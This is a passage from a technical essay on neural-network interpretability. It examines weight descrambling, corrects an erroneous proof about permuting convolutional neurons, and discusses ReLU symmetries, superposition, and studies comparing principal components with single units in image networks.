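To see how quickly this happens, suppose W multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 2, and the signal is always (1, 1) or (−1, −1). With noise only, the first principal component of the preactivations lies along the first unit. The signal rotates it 25 degrees from that direction at α = 1, less than 3 degrees at α = 0.2, and less than 1 degree at α = 0.1. Once the noise is strong, halving α cuts the deviation to about a quarter. But recovering distances from a recording requires a fair amount of signal, so networks such as DEERNet probably work some way from this limit.

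### A network that learns

The first three theorems take the weights as given. Theorem 4 covers training, for a network simple enough that its training equations can be solved exactly. The network has two layers of weights and no nonlinear function, so its output is W₂W₁x, and it learns by reducing the squared error in infinitely small steps. Sule and colleagues build on Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's solution for how such a network learns.

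The solution needs two more conditions. The first concerns the data: the principal components of the inputs must also be the input directions along which inputs and desired outputs are correlated. The second is that the weights start in the form

```
W₁  =  R Λ₁ Vᵀ          W₂  =  U Λ₂ Rᵀ
```

V holds the principal components of the inputs, and U holds the matching directions in the desired outputs. Λ₁ and Λ₂ are diagonal, and R is an arbitrary orthogonal matrix. The factor RᵀR in the product W₂W₁ is the identity, so R does not affect what the network computes. It describes only how the hidden units are arranged. Under these conditions, training changes only the diagonal entries of Λ₁ and Λ₂, so R remains in the weights throughout training.

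Descrambling each layer separately gives TΛ₁Vᵀ for the first and TΛ₂Rᵀ for the second, with the components sorted by size. If training changes which of two components is larger, they swap Fourier modes. The first result keeps only a set of gains and the principal components of the training inputs from the weights, so it doesn't contain R. The second still contains R because the descrambler acts on the output side of W₂, while the hidden units are on its input side. For example, if R swaps two hidden units, it swaps two columns of the descrambled matrix. Part of the descrambled second layer therefore comes from the random starting weights.

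In this simple setting, R can be removed from W₂. The descrambler of the first layer is TRᵀ, and multiplying W₂ on the right by its transpose gives UΛ₂Tᵀ. The input directions of this matrix are Fourier modes by construction. Amey and colleagues did something similar when they descrambled the link between DEERNet's two layers before interpreting W₂, and they found sinusoids on the input side of the second layer.

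Sule and colleagues call the condition on the data "quite restrictive", but they cite numerical work in which small violations did little harm. They also describe a case that approximately meets the condition, in which the desired output z varies equally in all directions and the input is Az plus white noise, where A is a fixed matrix. The autocorrelation matrix of the inputs is a multiple of AAᵀ plus a multiple of the identity, so its eigenvectors are those of AAᵀ, and the correlations between input and output give the same directions. A network that recovers a signal from noisy measurements roughly fits this case. DEERNet is such a network, but it has nonlinear functions and its distance distributions do not vary equally in all directions, so Theorem 4 models it only approximately.

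### Four computations of the same optimum

Sule and colleagues ran three gradient searches on DEERNet's first layer. One started from the identity and another from T. The third replaced DᵀD with the diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues and multiplied the result by T afterwards. They calculated TUᵀ directly with an eigensolver, a standard routine for finding eigenvectors.

The table gives the share of each matrix's norm that lay outside the output frequencies from −10 to 10.

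| Method | Share of norm outside the band |
|---|---|
| No descrambling | 0.786 |
| Search from the identity | 0.059 |
| Search from T | 0.054 |
| Search with diagonal DᵀD | 0.076 |
| Eigensolver | 0.0097 |

The three searches reached similar results but left five to eight times as much outside the band as the eigensolver did. (The caption to their table gives "less than 5%" for the descrambled weights, which is true only of the eigensolver.)

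The exact solution helps to explain the last figure, 0.0097. Frequencies from −10 to 10 make up 21 modes, and TUᵀ assigns the 21 largest principal components to them, so the figure reflects how little of the weight matrix the remaining components account for. Any layer whose weights are concentrated in about 21 directions of large preactivations would show the same sharp cut-off, whatever those directions were. Sule and colleagues take the sharper cut-off as a sign that the eigensolver may give clearer explanations. It is evidence of a better minimum, but a better minimum may not be easier to understand.

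The same reasoning may explain why the four descramblers looked so different while the descrambled weights were nearly identical. P is orthogonal, so it gives every principal component equal weight, including the many that carry almost no signal. Little constrains where the searches place those weak components, so their positions can differ from one descrambler to another. They nearly vanish in the product PW, which consists mostly of the few large components.

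### Whether an SVD is enough

If the best descrambler follows from an eigendecomposition, an analyst may not need to search for it. Sule and colleagues conclude that the procedure with the Cayley transform "may be circumvented in favour of an eigendecomposition". Amey and colleagues had taken nearly the opposite view, presenting descrambling as an improvement on principal component analysis, which for a weight matrix is essentially the SVD. They argue that the SVD of a scrambled matrix reveals only the rank, from which a designer can judge whether to make the layer wider or narrower but not what the layer does.

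The two groups disagree partly because they decompose different matrices. Amey and colleagues take the SVD of the weights W, which needs no data. Sule and colleagues mostly use the principal components of the preactivations, which also depend on the inputs. The two decompositions give the same output directions when the inputs are white, as in Theorem 2, but not in general.

For the weights, the algebra that applied to the link side of W₂ also applies to the output side of any layer, and it settles most of the question:

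```
PW  =  P · UΣVᵀ  =  (PU) Σ Vᵀ
```

PU is orthogonal because P and U are, so (PU)ΣVᵀ is an SVD of the descrambled matrix. Descrambling a layer's output side can therefore change only the output directions, while the gains Σ and the input directions V stay the same for every orthogonal P and every criterion.

The structure an SVD of the raw weights can reveal therefore depends on the layer's position in the network. In DEERNet's first layer, the input directions run along the time axis, which has a natural order, so an analyst can read them without descrambling. Sule and colleagues did this by taking the Fourier transform of the input directions of W₁, scaled by their gains. They found the same cubic streaks that appear in the singular vectors of the physical formula for the signal, but with more noise. The last layer's output directions run along the distance axis and are readable for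 the same reason.

Amey and colleagues are right about the sides of a matrix that face hidden units. Four of the six weight matrices in the second generation of DEERNet have hidden units on both sides. An SVD of one of these four gives readable gains, but both sets of directions are lists of numbers in arbitrary order. Principal components of the preactivations have the same problem because they are lists over the same units. They become smooth curves only when T replaces them with waves, and under the conditions of Theorem 2, the output side then contains only those waves.

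## The claim that convolutional networks are explained by permuting neurons

A convolutional layer can be written as one large matrix, which makes it a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat. The formula P = TUᵀ therefore also applies to it, once we know the principal components of its preactivations. In the first version of their preprint, *Emergence of the SVD as an Interpretable Factorization in Deep Learning* (2023), Sule, Spencer and Czaja concluded that for white inputs the best descrambler of a one-dimensional convolution is the identity, so the method returns the weights unchanged. They also proposed calling a network interpretable, for a given criterion and data, if its best descrambler approaches the identity as the sample grows.

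By September 2024 they had replaced this with the broader claim that descrambling a convolutional layer permutes its neurons "for optimal explainability". The permutation can be the identity, which leaves the neurons in their original order. Each claim is true of some filters and false of others, and the proof of the later claim contains an error.

### The proof, line by line

The proposition concerns a layer with one channel and stride 1, meaning that the filter moves one position at a time. The inputs to the layer must be exactly white, so that the autocorrelation matrix of the actual sample is the identity. The statement mentions only a convolution, but the proof needs a circular one, with the positions on a ring. Under these conditions, Sule and colleagues claim that PW = ΠᵀW, where P is the best descrambler and Π is a permutation matrix. Their argument has five steps:

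```
1.  The inputs are white, so the preactivations have autocorrelation WWᵀ.
2.  W is circulant, so the Fourier modes in T are eigenvectors of WWᵀ.
3.  Sorting these modes by gain, largest first, gives U = TΠ.
4.  The best descrambler is P = TUᵀ = T(TΠ)ᵀ = TΠᵀTᵀ.
5.  TΠᵀTᵀ = Πᵀ, since TTᵀ = I.
```

Step 3 needs Π because T lists the waves from smoothest to roughest, while U has to list them from largest gain to smallest. The first four steps are correct.

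Step 5 is wrong. TTᵀ = I lets us cancel T against Tᵀ when they are adjacent, but here Πᵀ is between them. Moving it out of the way would require TΠᵀ = ΠᵀT, which is false for most permutations.

A reader can check this by hand on a ring of two units, where T has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), both divided by √2. If Π swaps the two modes, multiplying out gives

```
TΠᵀTᵀ  =   1   0          Πᵀ  =   0   1
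           0  −1                  1   0
```

The matrix on the left flips the sign of the second unit, and the matrix on the right swaps the two units. The difference affects the score. Suppose each output is the input at its own position minus the input at the other. This filter has gain 0 on (1, 1) and gain 2 on (1, −1), so Π swaps the modes. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the preactivations (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which score 32 each. Swapping the units leaves the total at 64. Flipping the sign of the second unit gives (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which score 0.

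The proof shows that P = TΠᵀTᵀ. Tᵀ splits a signal into waves, Πᵀ changes which wave gets which amplitude, and T adds the waves up again. P therefore permutes frequencies, and in general it mixes the units.

Step 5 does hold when Π is the identity, which happens if the filter's gain never rises with frequency. For example, the filter (1, 3, 1) has gains 5, 3, 3 and 1 on four positions. It blurs its input, and descrambling can leave it unchanged, as the 2023 version says. The difference filter on two units is a counterexample to both versions, because its best descrambler is neither the identity nor any other permutation.

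### A test with the constant vector

We can often rule out a permutation without computing the best descrambler. Reordering the units leaves the vector (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged. The best descrambler must send a largest principal component to the constant mode, which is the only mode with a score of zero. So a permutation can be optimal only if the constant vector is a largest principal component of the preactivations. This holds for any layer and any data, as long as smoothness is the criterion.

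For a convolution on a ring with white inputs, the condition is that no frequency has a larger gain than frequency zero. The gain at frequency zero is the absolute value of the sum of the filter's weights. A filter without negative weights always passes, because the ups and downs of any other wave can't make that sum larger. A filter whose weights add up to zero, such as (−1, 0, 1), always fails unless all its weights are zero. Edge detectors in general have weights that roughly cancel.

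On three units, take the filter x(l) − x(l−1), which subtracts the previous value on the ring from the current one:

```
 1   0  −1
−1   1   0
 0  −1   1
```

To keep the sums small, suppose the sample has three inputs, each with a 1 at a different position and zeros elsewhere. This sample is white apart from its overall scale, and its preactivations are the columns of the matrix. The first column, (1, −1, 0), has second differences −3, 3 and 0, so it scores 18. The other two columns also score 18, so the total is 54.

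All six orderings of the units score 54. The filter has gain 0 on the constant mode and gain √3 on both waves, and both waves have ω = 9, so the total is 3·9 + 3·9 however we arrange the units. The best rotation puts one of the two strong components on the constant mode and leaves the other on a wave, which brings the score down to 3·0 + 3·9 + 0·9 = 27. One way to get there is to leave the third unit alone and rotate the first two by a third of a turn:

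```
new unit 1  =  −0.50 × unit 1  −  0.87 × unit 2
new unit 2  =   0.87 × unit 1  −  0.50 × unit 2
```

The new units are mixtures of the old ones, and no relabelling of the old units achieves the same score.

### Where a permutation is optimal

Permutations can be optimal for filters that leave gaps. One such filter acts on a ring of five positions, numbered 0 to 4. Each output is the value at its own position plus half of each value two places away. The response to a single 1 at position 0 is (1, 0, ½, ½, 0). Its second differences are −2, 1½, −½, −½ and 1½, which give a score of 9. The responses to a 1 at each of the other four positions have the same score, so the total is 45.

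If we now store the units in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, units that were two places apart become neighbours. The same response becomes (1, ½, 0, 0, ½), with second differences −1, 0, ½, ½ and 0. Its score is 1.5, and the total falls to 7.5. No rotation can lower the total further. The filter has gain 2 on the constant mode, 1.31 on the fast waves and 0.19 on the slow ones. The reordering turns the fast waves into slow ones and the slow waves into fast ones, so the gains now decrease from the constant mode to the slow waves to the fast waves, which is the best possible order.

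Even in this case, the proposition gives the wrong permutation. Π swaps the pair of slow waves with the pair of fast ones. Applying the same swap to the units, following step 5, gives an order such as 0, 3, 4, 1, 2, which scores 22.5. Ordering the waves differently within each pair does no better. To find the permutation that works, one has to determine separately which reordering of the units has the required effect on the frequencies.

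Five units are also a favourable case. Apart from the constant there are only two frequencies, and some permutation can produce either order of the two. Larger rings allow much less. Suppose the number of units n is odd and the filter has a different gain at every frequency. An optimal permutation then has to carry each frequency as a whole onto another one. It turns the matrix that links each unit to its two neighbours into another circulant matrix with two 1s in each row, and such a matrix can only link units that lie some fixed distance m apart. The candidates are therefore the orders that take every mth unit, where m shares no factor with n. (The order can start anywhere on the ring.)

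On seven units, these orders produce three of the six possible rankings of the nonzero frequencies. A seven-unit filter whose gain is largest at frequency 0, followed by 1, 3 and 2, passes the constant-vector test but has no optimal permutation. On 31 units, these orders produce only 15 of about 1.3 trillion possible rankings. For filters other than blurs, an optimal permutation will usually be a coincidence or a sign that the filter has regular gaps.

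### Repeated gains

Even for a blur, the analyst may not recover the identity. A filter with real weights has the same gain on the sine and cosine in each pair, so that gain occurs at least twice. Sule and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes distinct eigenvalues, so it does not cover a circular convolution on three or more positions. Requiring an exactly white sample avoids the convergence question but does not fix the angle within each sine and cosine pair.

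For example, the filter (1, 3, 1) on four positions responds to a single 1 with (3, 1, 0, 1). The four responses have a total score of 88, the minimum. If we rotate the two slow waves into each other by an eighth of a turn, the response becomes about (2.56, 2.06, 0.44, −0.06) and the total is still 88. The two versions are equally smooth by this score, but only the first shows the filter plainly. When the sample is only approximately white, random sampling errors determine the angle, and a routine for finding eigenvectors can return either version or something in between.

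### Padding, stride and real inputs

Zero padding is enough to break the proposition even for the blur. The matrix for (1, 3, 1) on four positions is then

```
3  1  0  0
1  3  1  0
0  1  3  1
0  0  1  3
```

WWᵀ turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (17, 24, 24, 17), so the constant vector is no longer a principal component and no permutation can be optimal. The loss is small here. The stored order, the best of the 24 orderings, scores 116, while the best rotation scores about 105.6. The edges should matter less on a long row of positions, so for blurs the identity may come close to the optimum in practice.

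The argument still holds when the filter has a stride. If the circular filter (1, 3, 1) moves two positions at a time, only the rows (3, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 3, 1) remain. WWᵀ then has 11 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere, which is still circulant. WWᵀ is circulant whenever the stride divides the number of positions, because the dot product of two rows depends only on how far apart they are. The principal components are therefore still Fourier modes, now of the shorter output ring.

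Exactly white inputs are a strong assumption. Sule and colleagues acknowledge that it is stronger than the one in their theorem for white inputs, which requires only that the distribution be white, and they point to training methods that whiten hidden data. It is enough for the inputs to have the same statistics at every position of the ring, because their autocorrelation matrix is then circulant too, and the Fourier modes remain the principal components of the preactivations. The size of each component is the squared gain multiplied by the input's power at that frequency.

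Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so the constant-vector test is easier to pass on real inputs. A filter with gain 1 at frequency zero and gain 3 at another frequency fails on white inputs. It passes if the input has more than nine times as much power at frequency zero as at the other frequency and no third frequency is stronger. A filter whose weights sum to zero has no output at frequency zero, so it fails on all of these inputs.

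None of this has been tried on a trained image network by Sule and colleagues, whose 2024 version descrambles only the fully connected DEERNet.

### Positions instead of channels

Even if the proposition held, the units it reorders are positions within a single channel, which already have an order. Only the order of the channels is arbitrary, and a layer with one channel has no channels to reorder.

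A permutation of positions can even make the layer harder to recognise. In the five-unit example, the optimal order turns the first of these matrices into the second:

```
stored order              order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3

1   0   ½   ½   0         1   0   ½   ½   0
0   1   0   ½   ½         ½   0   1   0   ½
½   0   1   0   ½         0   ½   ½   0   1
½   ½   0   1   0         0   1   0   ½   ½
0   ½   ½   0   1         ½   ½   0   1   0
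```

On the left, each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, which makes it easy to see a filter sliding along the ring. On the right, the columns are smoother, as the criterion requires, but each row is shifted by two places and the sliding filter is harder to spot. Reordering the inputs in the same way would restore the pattern, but descrambling acts only on a layer's outputs.

Anyone can compute the filter's gains from its Fourier transform, without permuting neurons or running the network on data. Reordering neurons doesn't change the gains, a point that *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024) makes for permutations of units in general.

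### One matrix for each frequency

Real layers have many channels, and Fourier modes then solve only part of the problem. Take two input channels, two output channels and a ring of two positions. Write (a, b) for a filter that multiplies the value at its own position by a and the value at the other position by b. A layer needs one such filter for each pair of channels:

| | From input channel 1 | From input channel 2 |
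|---|---|---|
| To output channel 1 | (2, 1) | (½, −½) |
| To output channel 2 | (½, −½) | (1, 0) |

If we list the two positions of channel 1 first and those of channel 2 after them, the weight matrix is

```
 2    1    ½   −½
 1    2   −½    ½
 ½   −½    1    0
−½    ½    0    1
```

Each two-by-two block belongs to one pair of channels and is circulant, but the whole matrix is not. A circulant block turns a constant input into a constant output and an alternating input into an alternating one. The filter (a, b) multiplies the first by a + b and the second by a − b. The two frequencies therefore never mix, and the layer splits into two small matrices that act on the channels:

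```
constant:    3   0          alternating:    1   1
             0   1                          1   1
```

Signals that are constant along the ring stay in their own channel, with gains 3 and 1. For alternating signals, the layer adds the two channels and sends the sum to both outputs, so the gain is 2 along the channel direction (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1).

The same construction works for any number of channels and positions. We take the Fourier transform of every filter and, for each frequency, collect the values into a matrix with one row for each output channel and one column for each input channel. Most of these matrices contain complex numbers, because a filter can shift a wave as well as scale it. For a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 by 32 grid that wraps round at its edges, this gives 1,024 matrices of size 64 by 64 instead of one matrix with 65,536 rows.

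An SVD of each small matrix gives the singular vectors of the whole layer, each of which combines a wave along the positions with a direction among the channels. The waves are the same for every circular convolution of that size, but the channel directions come from the learned weights and can differ between frequencies, as they do in the example. Step 2 of the proof therefore does not extend to several channels, because the Fourier modes alone no longer give the eigenvectors of WWᵀ.

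A further problem is that the smoothness criterion treats all four units of the flattened layer as a single ring. This makes the last position of channel 1 a neighbour of the first position of channel 2, although nothing in the image makes them adjacent. The layer turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (3, 3, 1, 1), so the constant vector fails the test. With white inputs, the stored order scores 84, the best of the 24 orderings scores 36 and the best rotation scores 20. The best ordering keeps the positions of channel 1 as they were and reverses those of channel 2, so the same position in the two channels no longer corresponds to the same place in the image.

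An analyst could instead take second differences only along the positions within each channel. This removes the false neighbours, but the criterion then cannot order the channels. The score stays the same under any rotation that mixes the channels in the same way at every position, including any reordering of them. To order the channels, an analyst has to add a criterion that compares one channel with another.

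The choice of matrix matters for such a comparison. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to write a convolution as a matrix product. One uses the large matrix discussed so far, with a row for every output channel at every position. The other uses a matrix with one row per output channel, containing all the weights of that channel's filters, and multiplies it by a table of the image patches to which the filters are applied. For 64 input and 64 output channels with three-by-three filters, the second matrix has only 64 rows and 576 columns. Praggastis and colleagues prefer it because it describes what the layer does at every position at once, whereas the large matrix repeats each filter many times, which obscures that all positions share it.

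In the small example, the compact matrix has the rows (2, 1, ½, −½) and (½, −½, 1, 0). The products of these rows with each other and with themselves are

```
5.5   1
1     1.5
```

This is the average, over the two frequencies, of each small matrix times its transpose. The compact form therefore merges the channel directions of all frequencies into one set. Its leading direction is about 13 degrees from channel 1, which places it between the leading direction for constant signals, which is channel 1 alone, and the one for alternating signals, to which both channels contribute equally. The compact form loses the detail about separate frequencies, but its rows are the channels, whose order in a convolutional network is arbitrary.

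## What permutations preserve, what rotations change, and features spread over several units

Because permutations keep each unit intact while rotations mix units, permutations are safer for ordering the channels of a convolutional network. However, they cannot separate features that share units.

### Which transformations pass through ReLU

Swapping two units has the same effect before or after ReLU, but rotating them usually does not. Suppose the preactivations are (2, −1) and we rotate them by 45 degrees:

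```
R  =  1/√2  ×   1   −1
                1    1
```

Rotating (2, −1) counterclockwise by 45° gives about (2.12, 0.71), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (2, 0), which the rotation turns into about (1.41, 1.41). The results differ because the −1 affects both rotated numbers unless ReLU sets it to zero first.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out exactly which transformations avoid this problem. For a nonlinear function σ, they look for invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. Replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂B⁻¹ then leaves the network's output unchanged. For ReLU, A has to be a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix with positive entries, so it can only reorder and rescale the units.

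The general proof uses derivatives and covers many nonlinear functions, but for ReLU a few test inputs are enough. Suppose A is invertible and ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for every x. If x is −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere, the right side is zero, so column j of A has no negative entries. Changing the −1 to 1 then shows that A and B have the same column j, so A = B. Now let x be 1 in position j, −1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. The right side is column j of A, so ReLU(aᵢⱼ − aᵢₖ) = aᵢⱼ for every row i, which is impossible if aᵢⱼ and aᵢₖ are both positive. Each row of A therefore has at most one nonzero entry. Because A is invertible, each row has exactly one, and these entries lie in different columns.

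Other nonlinear functions allow more or less freedom:

| Nonlinear function | Transformations that pass through it |
|---|---|
| None (a linear layer) | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Permutations with positive rescaling |
| Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them | The same as ReLU |
| Logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped function from 0 to 1 | Permutations only |
| GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | Permutations only |

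The first row explains why R could be any orthogonal matrix in the linear network that Sule and colleagues analysed. An orthogonal matrix commutes with ReLU only if it is a permutation, because any rescaling would change lengths. The descrambled weights of a convolutional layer would therefore belong to an actual network with the same output if the best descrambler were a permutation, but not if it were any other rotation.

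Many developers train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which Godfrey and colleagues note reduces the scaling symmetry. Permutations are unaffected because the penalty doesn't depend on the order of the units.

They also tried both transformations on a small five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They transformed the channels of one layer just before ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. A random reordering and rescaling reduced accuracy significantly less than a random rotation did. This fits the theory, since the later layers can exactly undo the reordering and rescaling but not the rotation. However, a random rotation spreads every channel over all the others, so a milder rotation might reduce accuracy less.

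### Reordering weights instead of units

A permutation leaves the network's output unchanged only if it moves whole units. In the small network at the start of the first section, unit A has the weights 2 and −1. If we swap only these two weights, A's preactivation for the input (3, 1) falls from 5 to −1, and the network's output falls from 25 to 10.

Qiu and Suda's *Train-by-Reconnect* (2020) uses this effect to train networks. The method gives each unit random weights and stores a sorted list of them. An ordinary optimiser adjusts the weights for a fixed number of steps, and the method then replaces each new weight with the value of the same rank on the unit's list. For example, if a unit starts with (0.3, −0.5, 0.1) and the optimiser moves it to (0.2, 0.6, −0.4), the method resets it to (0.1, 0.3, −0.5). This cycle repeats until training ends, when each unit has exactly the random numbers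 it started with, in a different order.

On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, this gave a test error of about 0.24%, slightly better than the optimiser achieved alone. On CIFAR-10, resetting after every step reduced the accuracy considerably, while letting the optimiser run for 2,000 steps between resets, the longest interval, gave the best final accuracy. In a more extreme test, Qiu and Suda gave a network without hidden layers only one nonzero weight value and set 40% of its weights to zero. Moving the zeros around was enough to reach about 85.5% accuracy on MNIST.

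They also sorted the weights of each unit in VGG-16 and found that the 4,096 sorted lists from one layer were almost identical. They infer that training stores most of its information in the positions of the weights. The training results support this better than the sorted lists do, because long lists of random numbers from the same distribution are also nearly identical once sorted. The experiments cover small image datasets, and the method still needs an optimiser that changes the values between resets.

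None of this supports the claim that permuting neurons explains a network. Qiu and Suda's method reorders each unit's incoming weights separately, and it trains a network because these reorderings change the output.

### Two layers with the same picture

Descrambling leaves the network itself unchanged, unlike the random rotations, but the descrambled weights PW no longer show which directions were units.

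Take any layer W and any orthogonal matrix R, and feed the same inputs to the layers W and RW. Each quantity in the descrambling calculation then changes as follows:

```
                          layer W       layer RW

preactivations            S             RS
autocorrelation           SSᵀ           R SSᵀ Rᵀ
principal components      U             RU
best descrambler          TUᵀ           T(RU)ᵀ  =  TUᵀRᵀ
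descrambled weights       TUᵀW          TUᵀRᵀ · RW  =  TUᵀW
```

The last line is the same in both columns, so the two layers produce the same picture. The argument works only if the eigenvalues are distinct, we use the same T for both layers, and our rule for choosing the signs of the components does not refer to the units. For example, we could choose each sign so that the component responds positively to the first input (assuming it responds at all). A rule such as "make the first entry positive" could give opposite signs for the two layers.

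P has the same score for the layer W as PRᵀ has for RW, under smoothness or any other criterion that depends only on the transformed preactivations or the transformed weights. As P runs through all orthogonal matrices, so does PRᵀ, so the two layers have the same set of best pictures, although a gradient search that stops early may return different ones. The argument fails if the analyst allows only permutations, because PRᵀ is usually not a permutation even when P is.

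For example, suppose W doubles its first input and leaves its second unchanged, and R is the 45-degree rotation above.

```
W  =   2   0          RW  =   1.41   −0.71
       0   1                  1.41    0.71
```

With white inputs, the principal components for W are the units themselves, so its best descrambler is T. For RW, the components are the columns of R, and TRᵀ works out to a plain swap of the two units. Both calculations give the descrambled matrix

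```
1.41    0.71
1.41   −0.71
```

These rows happen to be the units of the second layer in reverse order. In the first layer, no unit has these weights.

If we add ReLU and an output that sums the two units, the rotation changes the output. For the input (1, −1), W gives preactivations of (2, −1) and an output of 2, while RW gives preactivations of (2.12, 0.71) and an output of 2.83. Applying the opposite rotation to the output weights changes them from (1, 1) to (0, 1.41). This would restore the original output in a linear network, but with ReLU the output is 1 instead of 2.

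Changing the output weights would not solve the problem. The output of a ReLU network bends wherever a preactivation changes sign. For W, this happens along the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, and for RW it happens along x₂ = 2x₁ and x₂ = −2x₁. Output weights can make a bend sharper or remove it, but they cannot move it to another line.

The descrambled weights, PW, retain the layer's gains and input directions but not the unit basis, the set of directions on which the nonlinear function acts. An analyst who also keeps P can recover this basis, since PᵀPW = W. But Amey and colleagues interpret PW, so their finding that 100 networks gave the same interpretation does not show whether the nonlinear function acts on the same directions in those networks.

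### Evidence that units are special

If the nonlinear function acts on units one at a time, single units might be easier to interpret than other directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes a test of this idea on AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. Network dissection compares the image regions where a channel is active with regions that people have labelled with a concept, such as a lamp or a striped texture. It then counts the distinct concepts that at least one channel matches.

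The test compares two explanations of why some channels match concepts. Interpretable directions could be common, with the channels no better than any others, or the channels could be special, so that mixing them should reduce the number of matches. The experimenters applied random rotations of increasing size to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet they had trained to recognise scenes. The number of matches fell as the rotations grew. Complete rotations also reduced it significantly in networks trained on other data. Lost information cannot explain the decline, because the rotated layer contains the same information as the original, and a network that first undoes the rotation gives the same output.

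Godfrey and colleagues suggest that ReLU is the reason, and their analysis of its symmetries gives a possible mechanism. The transformations that pass through ReLU are exactly those that map the positive axes of the units onto one another. If all of these transformations preserve a finite set of directions, that set contains only unit axes, possibly with the sign reversed. ReLU therefore singles out the unit axes, unlike a linear layer, which singles out no directions.

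The rotation experiment was repeated on three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In a standard ResNet-50, a residual network, rotation reduced the number of interpretable channels. In a version without ReLU at the output of each residual block, the number stayed about the same. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks a nonlinear function at that point, rotation increased the number.

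This is good evidence that the advantage of single channels depends on the nonlinear function. The two networks without one started with far fewer interpretable channels, so their counts could not fall as far, but that can't explain the rise in ConvNeXt. The comparison is also limited because network dissection detects only concepts on its list, so a channel that responds to something unlisted counts as uninterpretable. Random rotations also compare units only with typical directions, so a carefully chosen rotation might do better.

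### Features that share units

Suppose a layer represents two features, with strengths a and b, in two units:

```
unit 1  =  0.71 × (a + b)
unit 2  =  0.71 × (a − b)
```

Suppose two units have the values 0.71(a + b) and 0.71(a − b), where a and b are features. If a = 3 and b = 1, the units are about 2.83 and 1.41. Swapping them changes their order, but each unit still depends on both features. A permutation can place units that share features next to each other, but it cannot change what any unit responds to. A rotation can separate the features, because 0.71 times the sum of the units is about a, and 0.71 times their difference is about b.

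An analyst still has to find the right rotation. If a and b are uncorrelated and a varies more than b, the principal components of the preactivations point along the two features. If a and b vary equally, the components are arbitrary.

Descrambling for smoothness would not help in either case, because T spreads each component over the units again. On two units, T turns separate features a and b into the mixture above. If a varies more than b, the best descrambler of the mixed layer is the identity, so the method leaves the features mixed. It would also mix the features of a layer that had one feature per unit.

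Features can also lie along directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose feature a lies along (1, 0) and feature b along (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees apart. If only one feature is active at a time and both are equally strong on average, the first principal component lies halfway between them and the second measures their difference, so neither component represents a single feature. No rotation can put these features on separate units because rotations preserve angles, but a non-orthogonal matrix could.

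With three features in two units, no linear transformation is enough. Let the features lie along three directions that are 120 degrees apart:

```
a:  (1, 0)          b:  (−0.5, 0.87)          c:  (−0.5, −0.87)
```

A new unit responds to a alone only if its direction is perpendicular to both b and c. In a plane, no direction is perpendicular to two others unless those two lie along the same line. If all three features are present at strength 1, their contributions add up to (0, 0), the same as if none were present.

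The layer can still be useful if the features rarely occur together. When only a is present, at strength 1, the dot products of the units' activations with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which identifies the feature correctly. When a and b are both present, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identify the right two features but halve their strengths.

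Researchers call this arrangement superposition. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) states the hypothesis that a layer in an image network has several interpretable directions that are not perpendicular to each other. Superposition would explain polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things.

### Principal components and units in AlexNet

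Dey, Taylor and colleagues made the most direct comparison of units with a chosen rotation in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025). They recorded the preactivations of each AlexNet layer for ImageNet images and computed their principal components. To show what a unit or component represents, they chose evenly spaced points along its direction and found the image patches whose preactivations came closest to each point. These patches form a row that should change gradually from one end to the other.

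Twenty-two participants then saw two versions of each row, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and had to pick the one with a coherent transition. In every layer, they did better on average with principal components than with units. The difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

Dey and colleagues also measured how much of a layer's variance a few directions can account for. In the first fully connected layer, the 42 largest principal components account for 80% of the variance. Matching that share with single units requires the 2,782 highest-variance units, about two thirds of the layer. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced the network's accuracy more than removing the same number of high-variance units.

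Principal components always capture at least as much variance as the same number of units, because they are defined as the perpendicular directions that capture the most. In the four-point example from the first section, the first component has 90% of the variance and each unit has 50%. Only the size of the gap is informative. In AlexNet it is very large, which shows that the units of that layer vary together in a small number of patterns. The removal test has a similar bias, since deleting components removes more of the signal than deleting the same number of units.

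The user study does not have this problem, but it measures something narrower than understanding, because a participant can recognise a gradual change without knowing what the direction represents. A component halfway between two features could also produce a smooth row of patches. Units may be at a disadvantage too, because real images activate many units at once and there may be no patch close to a point where only one is active. The study is consistent with the decline that network dissection found in AlexNet, because the study compares units with the directions of greatest variance, while network dissection compares them with random directions.

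In an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built 28 artificial filters that detect stripes and differ in frequency, angle and phase. Principal component analysis recovered frequency and phase but missed angle. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals and does not require perpendicular directions, recovered all three.

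They then applied both methods to the first two layers of InceptionV1, an image network from 2014. They expected seven kinds of variation based on earlier studies of its channels, three in the stripe detectors and four in colour contrasts. With 16 components, principal component analysis missed two of the seven in the first layer and one in the second, while independent component analysis found all of them in both. The researchers judged the matches by eye and warned that they were more likely to notice what they expected to see. But the correct answers are known for the artificial filters, and there principal component analysis's requirement that directions be perpendicular plausibly explains its failure.

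### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

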